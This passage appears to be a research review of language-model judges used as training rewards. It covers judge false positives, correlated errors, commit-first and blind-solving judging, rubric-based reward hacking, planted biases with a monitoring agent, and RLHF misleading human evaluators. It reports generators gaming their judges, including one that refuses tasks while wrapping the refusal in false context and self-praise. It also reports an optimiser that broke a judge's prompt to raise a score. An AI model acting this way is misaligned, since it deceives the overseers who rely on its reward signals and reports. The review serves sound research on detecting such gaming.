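However, the ceiling depends on the generator's current accuracy, which training can lower. Rentschler and Roberts's generator got over 90 percent of answers right at its best, so its gap could not have exceeded 10 points at that point. The ceiling rose as accuracy fell. A developer who measures accuracy once and keeps relying on the resulting ceiling could miss such a rise.

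A small gap doesn't prove that a judge is reliable either. If accuracy is 50 percent and the judge misjudges 30 percent of the correct answers and 30 percent of the incorrect ones, the two kinds of error cancel and the gap is zero.

### Selection alone opens the gap

Zhou found the same pattern in code without training a model. Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode on, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and then judged them itself. Zhou used hidden unit tests to determine which programs were correct.

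With one program per problem, the acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge picked the best of 16 programs, the gap grew to 58.8 points (95 percent confidence interval, 50.6 to 66.9). The true pass rate of the selected programs rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

Acceptance inevitably rises somewhat, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a program that the judge accepts. The pass rate matters more, and it hardly moved, so the judge's choices barely helped find working programs. The experiment also shows that the gap doesn't depend on suppressing the generator's reasoning, although it tests selection rather than training.

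The judge's instructions had a large effect on how many programs it accepted. Zhou gave the same 1,920 programs to Llama-3.1-8B with a strict prompt and with a lenient one. Llama's acceptance rate for the selected programs was 11 percentage points below their true pass rate with the strict prompt and 72 points above it with the lenient one. The strict prompt didn't make Llama a better judge. In a related test, a strict prompt led it to reject all the wrong programs but also 90 percent of the correct ones.

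### Why requiring agreement failed

One defence is to accept an answer only if several different judges accept it. Zhou tried this on the answers from the main experiment, with Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B as judges. In the best of three runs, 55 percent of the wrong answers still passed all three judges, and the average across the runs was 65 percent.

In that best run, the strictest of the three judges accepted 57 percent of the wrong answers by itself, and requiring all three to accept lowered this only to 55 percent. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would have accepted 47 percent, so shared errors account for 8 of the 55 points. Most of the failure occurred because self-training had produced wrong answers that each judge tended to accept on its own.

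Shared errors mattered more in code. Before any selection or training, three judges all accepted 16.4 percent of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

Zhou proves that voting rules under which an extra acceptance never lowers the score, such as majority votes, averages and the requirement of unanimity, must fail because they favour more plausible answers. The proof assumes that each answer has a single level of *plausibility*, that each judge's probability of accepting an answer never falls as its plausibility rises, and that the judges decide independently once the plausibility is known. If an answer is plausible enough that every judge is almost certain to accept it, the combined verdict is almost certain to be acceptance as well.

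Suppose three judges each accept 20 percent of clumsy wrong answers and 90 percent of polished ones, and the generator writes equal numbers of both. Each judge accepts 55 percent of the wrong answers overall. If their verdicts were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 17 percent of the time (0.55³). They actually do so 37 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.9³), because all three tend to accept the same polished answers. If training leads the generator to write only polished answers, the figure rises to 73 percent (0.9³).

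The proof depends on shared plausibility, so it wouldn't apply if a feature that made one judge more likely to accept an answer made another more likely to reject it. Zhou's data fit this assumption only loosely. The correlations between pairs of judges were between 0.29 and 0.38, so much of each judge's behaviour wasn't shared with the others. The proof also assumes that the generator can write wrong answers that are plausible to every judge, which only an experiment can establish.

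Zhou therefore rewarded the generator when all three judges accepted its answer. Accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, compared with an average of 65 percent after training on the generator's own verdicts alone. By the end, the panel accepted correct answers only 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones, down from 36 points. To satisfy all three judges, the generator had to learn features that convinced judges in general. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, accepted 85 percent of the wrong answers, up from 56 percent.

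Rentschler and Roberts got a similar result when they averaged four judges instead of requiring unanimity. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

Judges also share errors on ordinary outputs that no generator has optimised. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this to an effective number of independent judges:

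10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The correlation was stronger among the high-accuracy frontier judges tested, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure of 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes from nine judges in seven model families. Its panel did no better than its best single judge. Adding judges therefore gives a developer much less protection than their number suggests, even before training begins to favour the errors the judges share.

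### Committing to an answer first

Zhou's remedy, *commit-first judging*, makes the judge solve the problem before using the candidate's answer. The judge writes its own answer in machine-readable form and accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. The candidate's answer can stay visible throughout.

For example, suppose the correct answer is 42 and the generator has written 36 with tidy working. An ordinary judge reads the working, finds each step reasonable and accepts the answer. A commit-first judge has to write down its own answer first. If it writes 42, the generator's answer fails, however convincing the working is.

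On a sample of 128 answers, Zhou first told Qwen3-4B to recompute the solution itself and to reject the answer if unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. With commit-first judging, it accepted 1.2 percent, which is only about one wrong answer in a sample this small, and its own answer was correct 97 percent of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, commit-first judging reduced the false-positive rate to 3.5 percent.

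A stricter version, *blind solving*, hides the candidate's answer until the judge has finished its own. Zhou tested this on all 1,319 questions. Self-training had made the generator's wrong answers more convincing to ordinary judges, but it did not raise this judge's false-positive rate, which was 1.2 percent before self-training and 1.0 percent afterwards. The judge accepted 97 percent of correct answers.

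There is a simple reason for the low rate. A judge that solves the problem independently can match a wrong answer only if its own answer is also wrong, so

FPR ≤ 1 − solve accuracy

where the solve accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the generator got wrong. For a judge that solves 93 percent of these, the limit is 7 percent. The actual rate is usually lower, because the judge must also make the same mistake as the generator. The limit doubles as a test of independence. The judge that Zhou told to recompute had a false-positive rate ten times as high as the limit, so the candidate's answer must have influenced its verdict.

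Zhou then used blind solving as the training reward for Qwen3-4B. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the true false-positive rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. An ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65 to 89 percent during training. The generator's accuracy stayed almost flat under both rewards.

In three runs with the Gemma generator, a blind-solving Qwen3-4B kept the false-positive rate at about 0.5 percent. If two in five runs stay clean without blind solving, three clean runs in a row would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. In a more direct comparison on wrong answers from two of the inflated runs, Qwen3-4B accepted 62 and 64 percent as an ordinary judge, but 0.5 and 1.0 percent when it solved the problems blind. Some of this difference may come from extra computation, because the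 ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the blind solver had its reasoning mode on and could write 2,048.

### A judge that can solve the task

Zhou's paper is a single-author preprint, so independent tests of the remedy are important. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports a small one. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the test suites, stored programs and a script for checking the results.

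Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs, eight in each of 12 rounds. Each program's score gave equal weight to its pass rate on visible tests and the verdict of Claude Opus 4.8, which used the default settings of a popular evaluation tool. The two best programs from each round were the starting point for the next. Gozel used hidden tests to check whether the programs were correct, and counted those that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden test.

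One task was to merge intervals that touch or overlap. With ordinary judging, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly even though they wrongly merged neighbouring intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge described what the faulty line did and cited it as a reason for full marks. With commit-first judging, there were no such programs in either run.

Commit-first judging made things worse on a second task, reading durations written as text. The number of high-scoring wrong programs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations, so programs with the same fault matched it. In one of the two runs, the final programs had an average score of 0.99 but passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's solution. Gozel treats this match as an observation from one run. The task had only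 three hidden tests, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

Gozel suggests first asking the judge to solve some of the tasks itself and checking its solutions against hidden tests, a check that cost pennies here. Neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the duration task in three attempts. Haiku solved the interval task in all three attempts, and Opus in only one. Haiku was also much harder to fool when it judged interval programs in the ordinary way, where 4 of 96 programs were wrong but scored high.

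Opus's low success rate makes its perfect result on the interval task look partly lucky. The judge commits to one solution before each run, and every program in that run depends on it. A judge that is right one time in three would usually commit to a wrong solution. Three attempts are too few to measure this rate well. A developer could still reduce the risk of a wrong solution by testing it before the run.

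Zhou's code experiment shows the same dependence on ability. The table gives the gap for best-of-16, in percentage points.

| Judge | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 22.5 |

Most of the smallest judge's own solutions were wrong, and committing to them increased the gap. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which compares 37 models, also finds that models better at solving problems tend to be better at checking solutions.

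Few developers use commit-first judging by default. Gozel examined the judge prompts that come with eight popular evaluation frameworks and found 24 for which the method would make sense, but none used it. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the candidate's answer in view, much like the recomputing judge that accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers in Zhou's test.

### An answer that can match

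Commit-first judging also needs a task where correct answers match. Correct solutions to a GSM8K problem end in the same number, but two programs that solve the same problem can look completely different. In Zhou's code experiment, the judge committed to a sketch of an algorithm and then had to decide whether the candidate's program was equivalent, which left room for error. This may be why a gap of more than 22 points remained even with the largest judge. Asking for a complete program instead of a sketch made little difference.

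For an essay or a summary, the judge's own version is only one of many good ones. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) studied the related case where the developer gives the judge a reference answer. On 500 pairs, the reference raised the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect answers, from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of this gain was automatic, because a correct answer repeated the reference. On summaries, a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. A judge's own committed answer could mislead it in the same way, and that answer may also be wrong.

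Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could commit to a list of criteria or executable tests, but leaves this to future research. Zhou also sets aside debate, in which a second model argues against the answer.

### Errors that differ from the generator's

Even an able judge needs to make different mistakes from the generator. Suppose a judge wrongly answers 30 percent of the questions the generator gets wrong. If the judge's wrong answer matches the generator's one time in 20, it accepts 1.5 percent of the generator's wrong answers. If the judge's wrong answer always matches, it accepts 30 percent. Training can move the rate from 1.5 percent towards 30 percent, because an answer that repeats the judge's mistake earns the full reward.

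In the main experiment, the generator and the blind-solving judge were the same model, but the judge solved 93 percent of the problems and the generator only 20 percent. Most of the generator's mistakes came from its restricted answer format, which did not apply to the judge, so the judge was unlikely to repeat them. This difference was favourable, because if both had worked in the same way, the reward would mostly have measured whether the model gave the same answer twice.

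*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examined that kind of reward. The model wrote several answers to each mathematics problem and earned a reward for those that matched its most common answer. At first this worked as well as training with the answer key. Later, the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided the collapse, apparently because it changed the model less. In a related experiment that trained the model on one problem at a time, training reversed its initial answer on only three of 25 problems. On the others, it made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong.

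Using a different model as the judge helps, but different models still share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. This is a problem for commit-first judging, because a stronger judge may make fewer mistakes but share more of its remaining mistakes with a strong generator.

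Measuring confidence may not reveal these shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, measuring each model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agreed. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident, with average agreement of about 0.85 and 0.78. But the sample had only about a dozen questions that both models got wrong, and the excess of matching wrong answers wasn't statistically significant.

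Known answers avoid shared model errors, and training may need only a few of them. When Rentschler and Roberts showed their judge the correct answer for 10 percent of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With 1 percent, it declined only slightly.

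## Exploiting judges where no answer can be checked

In mathematics, a few known answers can keep training on course. Essays and medical advice have no answer key, so the gold check has to be a person or another model, and outputs that fool the judge may fool that check too. In one experiment, a small generator outscored several leading models on a public benchmark by producing such outputs.

### A gold judge that makes the same mistake

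Liu and colleagues ran that experiment with everyday prompts that have no single right answer. They trained the Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 answers that the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, had scored from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score straight away, while others, called *reasoning judges*, wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for scores close to the gold judge's.

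The team then trained three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, using the judge's expected score as the reward. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored the generators' answers to 1,000 separate prompts along the way.

Training with non-reasoning judges led to ordinary reward hacking, much as Gao and colleagues had found. Most generators eventually got the top score of 9 from the training judge, while the gold judge's scores fell. A larger training judge generally delayed this decline and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the decline.

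With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who saw only these scores would wrongly conclude that reasoning judges had solved the problem. Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from the Llama-3.1-8B generator and found that it had learned to consistently refuse the task and surround the refusal with false context and self-praise that misled the judge.

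The gold judge's prompt already had rules against manipulative outputs, because early trials had produced some. The researchers added rules against this particular pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The outputs also misled a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, a strong model (here GPT-4.1) compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The Llama generator had a win rate of 89.6 percent on the creative writing prompts, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4). Its win rate on the hard prompts was only 39.1 percent. The other two generators did worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

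Zhou's wrong mathematics answers also convinced judges outside the training loop, but the answer key exposed them. With no answer key here, only a human reader caught the exploit. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the reasoning judges moved the hacking to the gold judge. A rising gold score is therefore good evidence of quality only if the gold judge's errors differ from the training judge's.

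### Why agreement is a poor guide

Liu and colleagues trained generators against several versions of the judge and found that a version's agreement with the gold judge on a test set poorly predicted the results of training. A developer would normally choose the version with the highest agreement. The table gives agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Result under the gold judge |
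|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, low reasoning effort | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, medium reasoning effort | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort |
| 8 billion, high reasoning effort | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |
| 4 billion, high reasoning effort | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
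| 8 billion, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

The rubrics were lists of evaluation criteria that the gold judge had written for each prompt. With them, the non-reasoning judge had the highest agreement in the table, but generators still exploited it. The effort levels refer to how much the judge wrote before scoring, on average 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high.

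The judges in the last two rows have almost the same agreement but opposite results. The judge in the last row learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without imitating the gold judge's reasoning. A judge that imitates this reasoning may also copy the gold judge's blind spots, so whatever exploits one exploits the other. Alternatively, imitation may make the judge harder to fool, leaving only strong exploits that work on many judges. The result with GPT-4.1 fits the second explanation somewhat better. Training a generator against a judge that had imitated a different model would help to distinguish the two explanations.

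Liu and colleagues also tried pairwise judges, which choose the better of two answers. Each output's reward was the share of the other outputs in its group that it beat. A group of eight has 28 pairs to judge, so training took about six times as long, and they therefore tested only the Llama generator. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0 percent of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8 percent, and training against them again led to different results. The generator trained against the reasoning judge reached win rates of 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8. It had again learned to deceive the judge, and this time it also did well on the hard prompts.

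### Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's

Many developers now use rubrics to compute the reward for open-ended tasks. The judge, often called a verifier in this setting, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If an answer meets criteria with weights of 5 and 3 but misses one with a weight of 2, its reward is 8/10 = 0.8.

This reward can go wrong because the verifier credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a panel of three judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that never affected the reward. The panel marked the same answers against the same rubrics as the verifier, to find the verifier's errors. It also compared answers from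 before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it, to find what the rubrics omitted.

The generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on medical or science questions. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria before training. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, which Liu and colleagues also used as their gold judge, agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

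Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had started to credit since the previous check. They measured what share of these, by weight, all three panel judges rejected.

| Verifier | Subject | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
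| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, about two-thirds of the generator's new gains were false. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise.

This share can rise even if the generator learns no new way to mislead the verifier, because once real improvement stops, most new credits will be errors. But GPT-4o-mini's rewards kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, so false credits were also accumulating. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the generator's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still improving at the end.

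The false credits were less conspicuous than the exploits in mathematics. GPT-5.4 sorted 53,447 of them by cause. In 36 percent, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35 percent, the verifier credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29 percent it accepted a loose match, such as a related but different concept. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The generator was drawing out more of the verifier's ordinary errors, so a developer watching for strange outputs would have noticed little.

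Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without a judge. At each check, the generator wrote ten answers per prompt with the rubric in its instructions. They then compared the average log probability per token that the generator assigned to these answers with and without the rubric. If the average is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the generator already writes much the same without the rubric as with it.

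In all four main runs, this gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. The verifier's reward peaked at or near the last step every time, so it never indicated that training should stop. However, the gap measures only how well the generator has learned the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

### What the rubric leaves out

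The strong verifier's low error rate did not make the medical answers better overall. The panel of three models preferred the trained generator's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original generator's answers on 78.4 percent when it judged without them.

On a seven-point scale, the trained generator's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. Overall quality fell by about 1 point, compared with 2.3 points after training with the weak verifier. In science, it fell by 0.3 points with the strong verifier and 1.7 with the weak one.

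The rubrics' structure is a likely reason. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9 percent depended on its being correct or leaving something out. During training, the answers went from meeting 28 percent of the first kind of criteria to meeting 43 percent, while the figure for the second kind fell from 52 to 50 percent. The answers also became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance.

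In an experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, incomplete rubrics did only gradual harm, while rubrics with reversed criteria cut the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9. This needn't contradict the medical result, because if a rubric's gaps fall at random, the remaining criteria still point in roughly the right direction. The medical rubrics had most of their gaps on one side.

No person decided between the panel's two verdicts. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so that bias can't explain why the panel preferred the original generator's shorter ones. But conciseness was one of the five qualities the panel rated, which may have counted against the longer answers. Each setup also had only one training run.

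The judges on the panel may also share blind spots. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which trains generators on rubrics with several judges, notes the same limit. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), doubt shared by the judges carries over to the trained model as refusals, even with a jury of several judges.

### Planting a bias and timing its discovery

When judges have many biases and nobody knows the true quality of an answer, it is hard to say which bias a generator exploited or when the exploitation began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against the rubric. A second copy checked for a chosen feature, and answers with that feature received a bonus of 0.5. The first copy's score,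 without the bonus, served as the reference for quality.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four such features on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. They considered exploitation to have started once the biased reward had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They applied 12 versions of this rule and used the most frequent result.

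They also measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. The *odds ratio* is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. If 20 percent of good answers and 10 percent of poor ones have the feature, the odds ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

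| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Features with a low odds ratio took longer to spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers spreads along with them because training rewards both, while a feature common in poor answers has to overcome their lower scores. The order stayed the same with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Still, the pattern comes from only six runs. In the remaining two settings, blessings in instruction tasks and the fixed format in health answers, the generator never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute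 this to how rarely these features appear in those tasks, which fits the exposure measure of Lyu and colleagues.

Once exploitation had started, the feature usually spread quickly. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because the generator had difficulty producing it. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent of the time. A larger bonus did not make the format spread faster, so the speed depended on the generator's ability.

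Training on the biased rewards also harmed the generator's real performance. On HealthBench, its score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a bonus but fell to 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. When instruction training rewarded self-praise, the generator scored 23.7 on a separate instruction test, compared with 33.3 without a bonus. Yet that generator scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers (10.5 compared with 8.5), so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen the worse generator. Wang and colleagues think its new habits may have suited the benchmark's judge.

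They also built a monitoring agent that compares outputs from different stages of training and looks for habits that have spread. It had access to the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not to the separate bonus. Its best version found exploitation in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because it was 82 steps late in one run. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. Because every run contained exploitation, the test doesn't measure false alarms.

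### Optimising a prompt

The same pressure arises when a developer optimises a model's instructions without training the model. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running such systems for contract review and software assessment. An optimiser model rewrote another model's prompt, and the system kept changes that improved the score.

In one contract-review task, a judge checked whether the agent's reason for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt to make every explanation include the terms the judge preferred. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent identified violations no more precisely than before. The test sets for this kind of task had at most 19 cases and the results come from single runs, so the exact size of the increase means little. But the optimiser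 did find the judge's preference using only scores and failed cases.

A judge can also overfit the examples used to tune it. In a separate system, an optimiser rewrote the prompt of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. With the new prompt, the judge matched senior engineers' scores on 80 percent of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but it matched only 51.9 percent of the reference scores on the full set of 54.

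The judge matched on 12 of the 15 directories in the smaller set and 28 of the 54 in the full set. If the same 12 matched in the full set, the judge matched on only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. But a model that Wahi had calibrated against the engineers produced the reference scores for those 39, so disagreement between that model and the engineers may explain some of the drop.

Four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions, such as tighter definitions of each score, did not improve agreement on the full set. Agreement rose from 23 to 28 directories only when Wahi made the judge write its explanation before the score.

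In an early prototype, the optimiser improved a judge's measured accuracy by deleting the rubric from its prompt. The scoring software could no longer read the judge's replies and silently recorded a 3 for every one. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the judge's own ratings had been. The system adopted the broken prompt, and a person found the fault later.

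### When people are the judges

Human evaluators can check what a model judge misses, as Liu and colleagues did, but training can also produce wrong answers that people find more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could tell when the evaluators were wrong.

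In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter generator read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The reward came either from a reward model trained on people's evaluations of such arguments or from a general one trained on public chatbot comparisons. In the second task, another generator wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had mostly used a few simple tests to check programs in a pilot study.

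The 35 evaluators for the stories had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
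| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the generators' accuracy. When the generator was trained with the specific reward model, evaluators misjudged its answers more than half the time. They spent as much time on the new answers as on the old ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. They also marked more of the wrong story answers as correct with 100 percent confidence after the generators were trained. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence figures as probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged evaluators from choosing 50 percent.

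In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the training behind the story results. They examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story. The generator received only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000, and GPT-4o judged that 89 percent of these shortened training passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The generator usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

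Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model: rewards rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, revised the reward model's prompt and had the generator reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 50 to over 70 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they withheld the full stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the generator didn't learn the task, but it probably doesn't explain all of the original result.

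In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also point out that cutting long inputs is common in training. Both sides agree that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about whether this setup represents normal practice.

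The critique does not undermine the finding that people who could read the passage accepted more wrong answers from the model after this training. But the results are weaker evidence of how often better-designed training would have the same effect. They apply most directly when the judge lacks the information it needs to check an answer, which is common with advice and long reports.

The criticism applies less to the programming result, although the generator received truncated descriptions for about a third of the problems, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of its effect.

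## Penalising answers the judge is unsure about

When a judge can't properly check an answer, its score may still show signs of uncertainty. Developers can lower the reward when the score is uncertain, an approach that researchers call *pessimism*. With several judges, the generator then gains less from outputs that only some of them overrate. This works only if scores tend to be uncertain when they are wrong.

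### Three ways to combine scores

The usual measure of doubt is disagreement within an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining several scores into one reward:

- The *mean* rule takes the average score.
- The *minimum* rule takes the lowest score.
- The *variance penalty* takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores. The developer chooses λ.

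Suppose five judges score three answers from 0 to 1, and answer C is wrong.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 four times, 0.1 once | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.7 five times | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C (wrong) | 0.95 five times | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Four of A's scores are 0.16 above its mean and one is 0.64 below it, so the squared distances from the mean add up to 0.512. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of judges, gives a variance of 0.128. Coste and colleagues divide by the number of judges instead, which gives 0.102 here and doesn't change the ranking.

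The mean ranks A above B, but the other two rules rank B above A because one judge gave A a very low score. All three rules rank C first. The judges agree about C, so there is nothing to penalise, whatever the value of λ. Zhou's panel of three judges had the same weakness after self-training, when it unanimously accepted most of the wrong answers.

The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. In this example, the penalty reverses the ranking of A and B once λ exceeds 0.04 / 0.128 ≈ 0.31. If the same judges scored from 0 to 10, the gap between the two means would be ten times as large but the variances would be a hundred times as large, so the threshold would fall to about 0.031.

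The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two reward scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves its predictions unchanged. Suppose one reward model gives two answers 1 and 2, and another gives them 7 and 6. They rank the answers differently, but the minimum rule uses the first model's score for both. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

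### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one cautious assumption about the true reward. They start with a probability distribution p over the rewards that an answer might deserve. For an ensemble, p gives each judge's score the same probability. An imaginary adversary then replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays a price for moving away from p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

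effective reward = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q‖p) }

Here E_Q[r] is the average reward under Q, KL(Q‖p) is the divergence of Q from p, and β sets how strongly that divergence is penalised. The solution takes three steps.

1. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, gives the adversary's best choice: Q(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/β) / Z. The constant Z is the average of exp(−r/β) under p. Low rewards become more probable under Q and high rewards less probable.
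2. It follows that log(Q/p) = −r/β − log Z. The divergence is the average of this expression under Q, so β times the divergence is −E_Q[r] − β log Z.
3. Adding the average reward, E_Q[r], cancels the first term and leaves −β log Z.

Written out in full, the result is:

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

For answer A with β = 0.5, exp(−r/β) is 0.165 for each score of 0.9 and 0.819 for the score of 0.1. The average is 0.296, and −0.5 × log 0.296 = 0.61. The adversary raises the weight of the low score from 20 to 55 percent.

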